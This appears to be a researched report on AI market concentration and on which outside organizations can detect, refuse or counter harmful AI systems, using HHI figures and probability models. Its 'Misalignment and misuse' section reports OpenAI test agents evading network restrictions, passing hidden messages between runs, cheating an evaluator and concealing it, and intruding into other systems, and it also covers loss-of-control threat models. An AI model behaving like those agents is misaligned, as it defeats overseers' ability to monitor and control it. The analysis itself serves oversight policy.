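# AI market concentration and the number of independent organizations able to check powerful AI systems

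## What counts as an independent check on an AI system?

An independent check on an AI system is an organization, outside the control of the system's developer or user, that can detect harm from the system, refuse to take part in it, or counter it. A regulator that can ban a product can be one, and so can a cloud company that rents out the computers the system runs on. The number of such organizations has become a question in AI policy because a few companies build the most capable systems, and a few more provide their chips, data centers and money. Economists use the term "concentration" for the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market or an input. Some researchers fear that concentration leaves too few organizations able to step in when a powerful system goes wrong. Others see more danger in many developers racing to stay ahead of one another.

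### Models, weights and computing power

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most current AI models learn from examples instead of following instructions that people wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this process. The model is a network of small processing units in layers, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. During training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Faults in a model are hard to find partly because nobody sets the finished weights by hand, so there are no written instructions to read through.

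For practical purposes the weights are the model, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. Many developers keep their weights secret and let customers send requests over the internet, so they can watch for abuse and close accounts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer can't recall the copies or stop someone from using them by closing an account. A model is only one part of an AI system, which is the finished product that people use. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface and web access.

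Developing a leading AI system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. That money goes toward data, skilled labor and computing power, or "compute", which means the chips, software and data centers needed to train and run models. Few organizations can afford this. Those that do are called frontier developers, which are companies or state projects that build models at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at systems no more than a year behind the best. It includes companies that greatly extend an existing frontier model, but not those that only build products on someone else's. Because the best systems keep improving, a developer that makes no progress for a year no longer qualifies, so the number of frontier developers can fall without any of them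 closing.

### Misalignment and misuse

Misalignment is a system's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intended. A serious case occurred in 2026 at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which was training and testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, on cybersecurity work. Between May and July the agents got around network restrictions, passed messages between test runs that were meant to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody directed the individual steps. This account comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief by 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke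 and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Say No?* that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July.

An AI system can cause harm without being faulty if a person directs it to do harm and it complies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a single subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, who used the company's Claude models to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and it can write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. The subscriber had the warrant requirement removed from the dossier tool. Anthropic found the activity and banned the account.

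Whether an organization counts as an independent check depends on who is causing the harm. Anthropic could act as a check on the subscriber because it was outside the subscriber's control. OpenAI could not be an independent check on its own agents, however careful its engineers were, so outsiders had to fill that role. One of them was METR, which evaluates AI models and investigated the incident. A developer's own leaders can also misuse its systems, and in that case they control every safeguard the company runs.

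### Detection, refusal and countering

Detection means finding out that a system is misaligned or misused, and being able to make that known. It requires information and the expertise to interpret it, and outsiders usually lack the information. Brundage and colleagues point out that most third-party evaluators, organizations that test AI systems they did not build, work from public documents and public products. A developer may use its most dangerous systems only internally, so tests of its public products would miss them. When developers do let evaluators in, they can influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluators publish.

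An evaluator that can lose its access by publishing an unwelcome result has a reason to soften the result, so detecting problems also requires some freedom from retaliation. To protect that freedom, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators inside a company have the same access as staff who do similar work, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and keep editorial control. The company could redact only narrowly defined sensitive material.

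Refusal means withholding something that a harmful use needs, such as a model, computing power, labor or legal approval. Whoever refuses must control that thing and have the authority to withhold it. They usually also need to know how it will be used, so refusal tends to depend on someone detecting the problem first. Refusing can also be expensive, since an engineer who declines an assignment may lose their job and a supplier that turns away its largest customer may go out of business.

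Countering means stopping or limiting harm that is already under way, for example by defending computers under attack or by deploying rival AI systems. Technical capability matters most for this function. The Mali case had the first two functions but not this one. Anthropic detected the project and refused further service, but the ban did not affect the platform, which already ran on its operators' own machines with a locally installed model. Shutting it down would have required control of those machines. The extreme case is loss of control, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines as a situation in which people cannot reliably steer an autonomous system, keep it within limits or shut it down.

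Rosenbacke and colleagues set a stricter standard. For them, control requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to intervene while intervention can still change the outcome. They don't count the ability to warn, audit or recommend as control. By that standard, very few outside organizations control anything in AI today. But a warning can still lead a supplier to refuse or a government to act, which is a reason to count detection as part of a check and to ask separately who can act on it.

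### Who could act as a check

Seven groups are the usual candidates. Most of them can do one or two of the three things well.

| Candidate | Detection | Refusal | Countering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival frontier developers | Can test a competitor's public products, rarely its internal systems | Can deny a harmful user their own models | Have models and staff of similar strength |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | Know who uses how much computing power, less often what for | Can withhold chips or servers | Can shut down machines they host |
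| Customers | Notice faults in their own use | Can stop buying | Can protect their own systems |
| Third-party evaluators | Have the expertise, and can look inside if the developer agrees | Only their own cooperation | Little or nothing |
| Governments and courts | Can compel disclosure | Can deny approval or ban a use | Can order a shutdown and defend networks, within their borders |
| The press | Can publish what insiders and documents reveal | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |
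| A developer's own staff | Know the most | Can decline the work or resign | Can switch a system off, if their employer lets them |

Governments come closest to having all three. Brundage and colleagues report that testing institutes in Britain and the United States have examined models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But a government's authority ends at its border, while the systems are used almost everywhere. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that governments depend on the same companies for some of their own operations. A government can also be the party doing the harm. A state agency was the customer for the Malian platform, which its designer built to get around a legal requirement for court orders.

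A developer's employees are not strictly independent, because they work under its control, and they are not an organization. They still belong on the list because they often know of a problem before anyone else does, and because large projects have always needed many people's cooperation. A whistleblower, an employee who reports wrongdoing to the authorities or the public, can supply evidence that no outsider could get. Advanced AI may weaken this check. Dictators have always needed other people to run the state, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that they no longer would if obedient AI systems could perform the state's key functions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) makes a similar point about coups, which traditionally take many conspirators but might take only a small group with highly advanced AI. If either is right, fewer people could be in a position to refuse,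 even if the number of companies stayed the same.

Several of these groups are more useful together. An evaluator's finding may reach a court through a newspaper, and the court has authority that the other two lack. Having more organizations may also help with detection, since the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observes that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

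### Builders, checkers and independence

In arguments about concentration in AI, people often conflate the number of firms that build frontier systems, the number of organizations that can check them, and how independent those organizations are. These can change separately. If two developers merge in the same year that a government opens a testing institute, there are fewer developers but not necessarily fewer organizations able to check them. A new frontier developer may also serve as a checker, because it has the skill to examine its rivals' products and the means to defend against them.

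Independence is a matter of degree. NASA uses a checking team with separate technical work, management and budget for software that astronauts' lives depend on. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer this arrangement as a test for AI. An evaluator that the developer pays and can dismiss meets at most some of these conditions. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial ties. They also want rules to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, and waiting periods for people who move between evaluating AI companies and working for them.

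Organizations with separate owners and budgets can still fail together if they rely on the same technology. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that three companies supply most of the language models that businesses use through paid interfaces, so a failure in those services could affect many companies at once. Engineers call this correlated failure. For example, a thousand banks that screen transactions with the same model may all miss the same problems.

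People who worry about losing checks on AI are mostly concerned with how many organizations can check AI systems, while people who worry about a race are mostly concerned with how many organizations build them. These worries conflict only where the builders themselves do the checking. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that neither concentration nor wide diffusion of AI is automatically safe, and that anyone predicting disaster from concentration has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

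### The two opposing claims

One side argues that concentration removes checks because it leaves fewer rivals able to recognize or resist a dangerous system, and fewer places for a dissenting engineer to find another job. *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a Brookings Institution working paper, warns that an economy running on one or a few models would share their vulnerabilities, and that dominant firms may gain growing influence over their regulators. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a few companies could acquire powers that have belonged to states, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that states are supposed to have. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the few people in charge of an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have a decisive advantage over the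 rest of their own country, and that liberal democracy would then depend on their goodwill and competence.

The opposing view is that fragmentation feeds a race, in which developers move faster than they would jointly choose because they fear a rival will get ahead. On this view, each additional developer might cut corners and also pushes the careful ones to hurry. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. The Brookings paper warns about monopoly but accepts that concentration may lead producers to take more account of accidents and malicious use, because competition might make them release products sooner and spend less on safety research. It adds that open models reduce concentration but also make abuse easier. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that any system strong enough to give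 its owner a decisive military advantage would also have a high probability of escaping its owner's control, so the usual reason for joining the race is also a reason to expect it to end badly.

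## How concentrated is AI, and is it concentrating other industries?

Both sides of that dispute assume that a few firms dominate AI. The claim is strongest for chips, where Nvidia supplies most of the world's computing power for AI. It is weaker for models. On one large marketplace, customers spend most of their money on one group of models but send most of their text to another, and the leaders have changed within months.

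### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. To calculate it, they square each firm's market share in percent and add the results. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. To make a score easier to picture, we can divide 10,000 by it to get the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI.

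If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, so the market is as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal firms. If the two smallest merge, the HHI rises to 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400 and the equivalent number of equal firms falls to 2.9. A merger between firms with shares *a* and *b* always adds 2*ab* to the index, in this case 2 × 20 × 10 = 400.

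American officials use the index to screen mergers. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, they presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points and either leaves the HHI above 1,800, which corresponds to 5.6 equal firms, or leaves the merged firm with over 30 percent of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption. The antitrust agencies kept these guidelines at the start of the second Trump administration, according to The Global Legal Post. The merger in the example would face the presumption, but a firm with 30 percent of a market could buy a startup with 1 percent without facing it, because the purchase would add only 60 points.

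The HHI is also relevant to correlated failure. Divided by 10,000, it is the probability that two randomly chosen dollars of sales went to the same firm, which is 30 percent in the four-firm example. But the HHI is a poor count of independent checks. It leaves out regulators and third-party evaluators, which sell nothing in the market, and gives small developers little weight. If one firm has half the market and fifty firms have 1 percent each, the HHI is 2,550, the same as for 3.9 equal firms. It doesn't show whether any of the fifty could find a fault in the leader's product.

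### Chips and data centers

A simple count of AI chips would be misleading because they differ so much in computing power. Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales* therefore converts them into "H100-equivalents". It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One of Google's newest chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. The conversion uses chips' specifications rather than their performance in practice, and most of the estimates could be off by half in either direction.

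Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. A 60 percent share alone adds 3,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), so AI chip supply is at least as concentrated as a market of 2.8 equal firms. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻*, an August 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives Nvidia about 90 percent of the market for AI accelerators, which would mean an HHI of at least 8,100, the equivalent of at most 1.2 equal firms. The 90 percent figure probably refers to sales, which would leave out many of Google's and Amazon's chips because the two companies designed them largely for their own data centers.

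Nvidia's profits attract challengers. Huxiu reports a 75 percent margin on high-end chips that sell for about $30,000 each, and counts some 150 companies working on more than 200 designs. The data-center revenue of AMD, Nvidia's nearest rival in graphics processors, more than doubled in a year to $6.7 billion a quarter. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that domestic suppliers such as Huawei hold more than half of the country's AI chip market. These Chinese suppliers make the world market less concentrated, but they do not necessarily give a developer in California another supplier.

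Ownership of the chips is more spread out. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest operators of giant data centers ("hyperscalers"), together owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the five were equal in size and everyone else were tiny, the HHI would be about 1,000, the same as in a market of ten equal firms. The true index is higher because the five differ in size. The ownership figures include chips that Google and Meta keep for their own use, so they do not measure shares of the cloud rental business. Epoch AI found that all Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers.

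### Frontier developers

A developer can control a lot of computing power without owning it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent almost all of what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore separately estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The last column of the table gives each developer's share of the total for the five.

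| Developer | Computing power used, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent confidence range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

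These shares give an HHI of about 2,200, equivalent to 4.5 firms of equal size. A market made up of these five developers would count as highly concentrated under the American guidelines, although no single developer dominates it. The ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI.

The five developers are only part of the market. They don't include any Chinese developers, and Epoch AI estimates that together they used less than half of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 percent. Other organizations could in principle use the computing power outside these five to build or examine models. That share may be shrinking, because Epoch AI expects OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power to keep growing faster than the world supply through 2026. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power this year, roughly three times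 what it spent in 2025.

### Four ways to count the use of models

The usual way to find out who leads a market is to add up sales. In *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), Thomas, a law professor at Tübingen, considered whether that works for AI. Thomas looked at revenue, downloads, web traffic and tokens (the units of text that a model reads or writes, often a word or part of one), and found it difficult to get data that cover the whole market or allow comparison between kinds of use.

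Market share measured by revenue leaves out people who use free chatbots and companies that run open-weight models on their own machines. Download counts don't measure use, because one copy may serve a million customers while another sits unused. Web traffic includes visits to chatbot sites but not requests that software sends directly to a model, so it is most useful for consumer products. For those products, MediaPost's *AI Market Is Starting To Look Suspiciously Like Streaming Video* (2026) found a few major players rather than dozens of equal ones. OpenAI's products alone have around a billion users, according to Epoch AI.

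Tokens measure work more directly, but they exaggerate the importance of agents. An agent sends its instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at each step, so the model processes the same text many times. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to models from dozens of suppliers, compared the size of requests in its study *State of AI 2026* (2026). In October 2026 the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a request from a person. Agents accounted for 79 percent of tokens on the platform in November but only 54 percent of spending there.

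Tokens and spending also produce opposite rankings on the platform. In late November, open-weight models processed 78 percent of all tokens, but closed models received nearly three-quarters of the money, so the average closed token cost roughly ten times as much as the average open one. The News International's *Chinese AI models overtake ChatGPT, Google’s Gemini in global usage* (2026) drew on the same platform's data in June and found only one American company, Anthropic, among the top five by tokens. Yet Anthropic took in more revenue than any competitor in July, despite charging more, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic is the 'Apple of AI'*. The choice between revenue and tokens can therefore change whether American companies appear to dominate AI.

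OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to compare models, so they probably switch more readily than a bank or hospital with a long contract. Many large companies also buy directly from an AI developer or through a cloud provider. Thomas proposes addressing such gaps by assessing competition as a whole, with more use of surveys, instead of treating market shares as a separate first step.

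Even with complete data, measuring concentration requires deciding which companies count as one firm. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a revision of the Brookings working paper on foundation models, reports that at the end of 2023 OpenAI had 39 percent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30 percent and Google DeepMind 7 percent. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Microsoft contribute 2,421 points to the HHI if they are counted separately and 4,761 if they are counted as one firm. The lower figure is appropriate for counting sellers, while the higher one is relevant to concerns about a fault in OpenAI's models.

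### Why the model layer may concentrate

Korinek and Vipra start from the costs of a foundation model, a large model that its developer or customers can adapt to many tasks. A developer must pay for the expensive first stage of training before selling anything. Adapting the model to a particular use costs much less, and answering one more request costs very little, so the average cost per user falls as the number of users grows. The computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. That is $130 per user with a million users but $1.30 with a hundred million, so a large developer can charge a price that would put a small one out of business.

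A single model can edit prose, check code and plan a holiday, so its developer can spread the training costs across many industries. Economists call this an economy of scope. It puts a company that builds a model for one trade at a disadvantage, unless the company has knowledge of that trade that general models lack.

High fixed costs limit how many developers a market can support. Suppose customers together pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to answer their requests, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $10 billion a year. At most six developers can cover their costs. If the cost of staying at the frontier then triples while the $60 billion only doubles, the limit falls to four. Korinek and Vipra report that spending on computing power for leading models had roughly tripled each year for 15 years. The number of developers that survive depends largely on whether the market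 grows faster than the costs, which Korinek and Vipra do not claim to know.

Data and talent add to the advantage of early developers. Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms, while other sites have restricted access. A study that Korinek and Vipra cite found that 79 percent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting programs. Newcomers may be able to replace some of this data with model-generated text, but that takes more computing power. Skilled researchers prefer employers with plenty of computing power and strong colleagues, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move. The share of new American AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 73 percent in 2022. This shift weakens outside checks as well as competitors, because a university that loses its AI researchers is less able to examine what companies build.

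The AI market is intensely competitive today but could still become concentrated. In 2024, the leading developers charged barely enough to cover the cost of answering requests. At those prices they recover none of their training costs, so some of them must eventually raise prices, find new investors or leave the market. Search engines and social networks went through a similar period of heavy losses before a few survivors came to dominate, which economists call "tipping".

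Korinek and Vipra find that some of the forces that tipped earlier markets toward a dominant firm are weaker in AI. Social networks tipped mainly because each new member made the service more useful to the others, but a ChatGPT user gains little when a stranger signs up. User data help improve models but are not the main source of progress. The economist Joshua Gans has shown that learning from users can even favor the firm that is behind, if each additional piece of data adds less than the one before. Habit is a stronger force, because people used to one product tend to stay with it.

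AI may become concentrated in a way that older platforms did not, because a developer with the best internal model can use it to build the next one faster. Unless progress gets harder at the same rate, the leader pulls further ahead with each generation. In the extreme case, a system that improves itself leaves one developer with a large monopoly. Such a lead would matter more to outside checks than any market share, because outsiders rarely see internal models.

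### What lets new developers in

The first evidence against tipping came from Korinek and Vipra's revisions. Their September 2023 draft described a market with one clear leader, OpenAI's GPT-4. A year later, 14 companies had produced models that beat the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. OpenAI's best model was then expected to win only 52 percent of comparisons against Google DeepMind's and 57 percent against Meta's, which ranked fifth. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

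Users have also paid less over time. OpenAI cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent in less than 18 months after releasing GPT-4, while improving the model. The average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 84 percent between January and November 2026. Part of that fall happened because users moved to cheaper models, so the 84 percent figure overstates how much the price of any particular capability dropped. The number of companies that run models for OpenRouter's customers rose from 78 to 131 over the year.

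Open-weight models account for much of this market entry. A company can offer one without paying for its training, and compete on the price and speed of running it. Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens was 31 percent in the first week of December 2025, then more than doubled in under a year. Researchers can also examine these models without the developer's permission, although the most capable systems are closed.

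Users can often switch easily between AI models. In *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, Hovenkamp (2026) argues that market share is an unreliable sign of market power in digital markets because many products are free and people can use several at once. He cites the growth of Grok, xAI's model, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as evidence that a dominant position can be fragile. In the first week of December 2025, a version of Grok was the most used model on OpenRouter, with about 12 percent of tokens. By June 2026, Chinese companies held most of the top places.

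The industry is more confident that AI is competitive. In November, CCIA (2026), a trade association whose members include several of the largest technology companies, published a study describing rapidly falling prices, frequent changes in which company leads, and startups taking most of the new revenue from AI applications. Its members have an interest in that conclusion because it is an argument against regulating them. The falling prices and changing leaders match OpenRouter's figures, but both would also be expected in the years before a market tips toward one or a few dominant firms.

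New firms also have to enter at the right level of the industry to act as a check. A startup that sells a legal assistant built on someone else's model adds to competition among applications, but it may lack the staff and access to find a hidden fault in that model. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes a dashboard that would make this easier to see. Along with market power, it tracks whether firms can enter and grow, how often the leaders change, how easily customers switch, and who has access to essential inputs. AI in 2026 would score well on turnover among the leaders and poorly on access to chips.

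### Possible futures and the risk of a bust

In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026), a policy adviser, asks how interchangeable models will become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one, and combines the possible answers into four scenarios. Gahntz does not try to predict which tendency will win.

In the "Generic AI" scenario, models are cheap to build and much alike, as medicines are after their patents expire, which lets many companies catch up with the frontier. Models are also interchangeable in "Brent Crude AI", but only giant companies can afford to build them, as with drilling for oil. In "Specialized Frontiers", models are affordable to build, and companies lead in separate fields where they have unusual data. In "Big AI", recent trends continue, with each generation costing more than the last, the best models remaining distinctive, and the largest companies dominating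 the field. According to Gahntz, only "Big AI" would justify the current valuations of the frontier developers.

Suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four futures, so even if there were many developers, a few companies could still refuse them chips or servers. Generic AI would have the most organizations able to build a strong model, and so probably the most able to test or resist one. It would also be the hardest to police, because a harmful user would have many models to choose from. In Specialized Frontiers, the best developer of biological models might have no equal able to check its work.

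A financial crash could change the market faster than technology does, but none of the four scenarios is mainly about one. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares AI with the American railroads and warns that dominant firms could absorb weakened rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, about a quarter of railroad mileage went into receivership, and bankers led by J. P. Morgan combined many of the failed lines into a few large systems. The tracks remained under the control of fewer people. AI's data centers could also outlast the companies that paid for them.

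In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a startup that built its own models, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of staying at the frontier was an important reason for these deals. All three startups had small market shares, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration, barely changed. But each deal took staff and technology from an organization that might have become a frontier developer.

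### Concentration among the companies that use AI

Whether AI concentrates other industries matters because large customers can also act as checks on AI developers. A bank with its own security staff can test a model before adopting it, and a developer will notice if a customer providing 5 percent of its revenue threatens to leave. A thousand small firms with the same total spending would find it hard to act together. But three large banks make fewer independent decisions than thirty medium-sized ones, and a very large customer can also misuse AI.

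Concentration was rising in many industries well before the current AI boom. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn, Katz, Patterson and Van Reenen, 2020) found in American census data that sales became more concentrated between 1982 and 2012 in all six sectors studied. The paper argues that globalization and new technology let the most productive firms take business from the others. These "superstar" firms earn high profits and spend a smaller share of their revenue on wages. Consistent with this, labor's share of income fell most in the industries where concentration rose most.

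Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson (2024) tested whether AI helps create such firms in *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation*. Companies rarely report what they spend on AI, so the researchers used résumés and job advertisements to estimate what share of each American public company's employees had AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, a company whose share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more than average had about 20 percent more growth in sales, 18 percent more in employment and 22 percent more in market value. The growth came mainly from new products, not from cheaper production.

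Companies that are already growing may hire more AI specialists, which would produce the same pattern even if AI did not cause the growth. To account for this, the study used the fact that some companies had long recruited from universities that happened to be strong in AI. When AI became commercially valuable, these companies could hire specialists more easily for reasons unrelated to their recent growth. The results held under this test. The gains went mostly to companies that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. At least in that period, companies that invested in AI were also adding staff, which bears on the fear that AI will leave fewer people in a position to refuse.

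*AI Adoption in America* (McElheran et al., 2024) found that fewer than 6 percent of some 850,000 American firms surveyed used AI in 2017, although most of the very largest did. Large firms had a head start because using AI then usually meant hiring specialists and building a system. A small firm can now pay for a model by the token and needs no specialists to start, so results from that period may not apply to generative AI.

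The evidence is mixed on whether generative AI helps weaker firms catch up. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant. With it, the agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The least experienced gained most, and the best gained little. If the same holds between firms, weaker companies should catch up. But *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis and colleagues, 2024) found the reverse among small businesses in Kenya. Giving randomly chosen entrepreneurs an AI adviser over WhatsApp had no average effect on performance. Those who had been doing well improved by about 15 percent, while those who had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse, partly because they asked for help with harder problems.

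Neither experiment measured market shares, and a support center and a Kenyan shop differ greatly from the large companies that Babina and colleagues studied. The Kenyan result does show that equal access to a model need not produce equal gains. Large companies may also keep other advantages. Korinek and Vipra point out that a manufacturer can adapt a model to its own records of production and machine failures, which a new competitor lacks. Developers can also favor some customers, as OpenAI did when it gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4.

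## When does the number of independent actors matter?

Whether having more independent organizations helps depends on how their decisions combine. Thirty banks that each test an AI model before buying it are more likely to find a dangerous fault than three banks, though not ten times as likely. But when suppliers decide whether to refuse a buyer, having more of them can make harm easier, because a buyer refused by one supplier can ask another. Basic probability theory is enough to work out the main cases. The probabilities in this section are illustrations, not estimates.

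### Detection

Suppose each of *N* organizations independently notices a certain fault with probability *d*. Each misses it with probability 1 − *d*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − *d*)ᴺ, and at least one notices it with probability 1 − (1 − *d*)ᴺ.

If *d* is 0.3, one organization finds the fault 30 percent of the time, a group of three finds it 66 percent of the time, and a group of five 83 percent. The second organization adds 21 percentage points, the fifth adds 7, and the tenth adds about 1. Losing one organization out of three is therefore much worse than losing one out of ten.

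Access can matter more than the number of evaluators. One evaluator who works inside the company and catches 80 percent of such faults is more useful than four outsiders who each catch 30 percent. If outsiders can't see the system at all, *d* is zero and adding more of them doesn't help.

### Refusal

Suppliers are substitutes when a buyer needs only one of them. Someone who wants a model for mass surveillance, for example, fails only if every developer refuses. If each of *N* developers independently refuses with probability *r*, they all refuse with probability *r*ᴺ. If *r* is 0.8, that probability is 0.80 for one developer, 0.51 for three and 0.33 for five. Going from one developer to five therefore raises the buyer's chance of success from 20 to 67 percent, even though each developer is as likely to refuse as before.

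Suppliers are complements when the project needs all of them. If it needs a model, a data center and a court's approval, one refusal stops it. If each of N necessary parties refuses independently with probability *r*, the probability of at least one refusal is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ. With three parties and *r* = 0.8, the project is stopped 99 percent of the time.

Most real projects need several kinds of supplier, but only one supplier of each kind. Suppose a buyer needs a model from any of three developers and servers from either of two cloud companies, and each company independently refuses with probability 0.8. All three developers refuse with probability 0.51, and both cloud companies refuse with probability 0.64, so the project fails with probability 1 − 0.49 × 0.36, or 0.82. Adding a third cloud company would lower that to 0.76. Requiring approval from a new licensing office with the same refusal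 rate would instead raise it from 0.82 to 0.96. These figures assume that the supplier is not the wrongdoer.

Refusing can also be a mistake. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of approving projects. In a "polyarchy", either of two reviewers can approve a project alone, while in a "hierarchy" both must agree. If each reviewer independently approves a project with probability *p*, a polyarchy approves it with probability *p*(2 − *p*) and a hierarchy with probability *p*². Suppose each reviewer approves 80 percent of good projects and 20 percent of bad ones. The polyarchy then approves 96 percent of good projects and 36 percent of bad ones, while the hierarchy approves 64 percent of good projects and 4 percent of bad ones. Which is better depends on how much damage a bad project does compared with the benefit of a good one.

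### Countering

Once harm is under way, the result depends on how the defenders' strengths combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways that individual efforts combine to provide a good that a whole community shares. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates them with a city under siege. If the overall strength of one wall decides the siege, the builders' efforts add up. If the attackers climb over the lowest stretch, only the smallest effort counts, which makes the defense a weakest-link good. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the defense is a best-shot good.

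Defense against an AI system can follow any of these rules. When companies lend staff and computing power to restore damaged networks, their efforts add up, so the distribution of resources matters more than the number of companies. If one of five developers with equal resources loses control of a system, the other four together have four times that developer's resources. If that developer instead holds 60 percent of the total, the other four together have only 40 percent.

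The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, uses asteroid defense to explain best-shot goods, since one successful deflection saves everybody. A software patch is similar, because one good patch protects everyone who installs it. If each of five companies has a 30 percent chance of writing a good patch in time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 percent, by the same formula as for detection. Keeping dangerous model weights secret is a weakest-link good when several companies hold similar models, because thieves can target the company with the worst security. If each of the five companies has a 90 percent chance of keeping its weights safe, the chance that all five do is only 59 percent.

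The rule also affects how hard each defender tries. Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall short by less than usual under the weakest-link rule, because nobody can leave the work to others when the least effort decides the outcome. They fall short by more under the best-shot rule, because one good patch is enough and everyone would like someone else to make it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same pattern in experiments.

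Varian's result is more discouraging when defenders' efforts add up. If identical defenders each weigh their effort only against their own benefit, their total effort stays the same however many there are, because newcomers only replace work that others would have done. The amount of effort worth making still rises with the number of defenders, because more people benefit.

### The unilateralist's curse

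Some harmful actions need only one willing organization. For example, any developer with a dangerous model could publish its weights, and the more developers that have such a model, the more likely it is that one of them will. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this happens even if everyone cares only about the common good.

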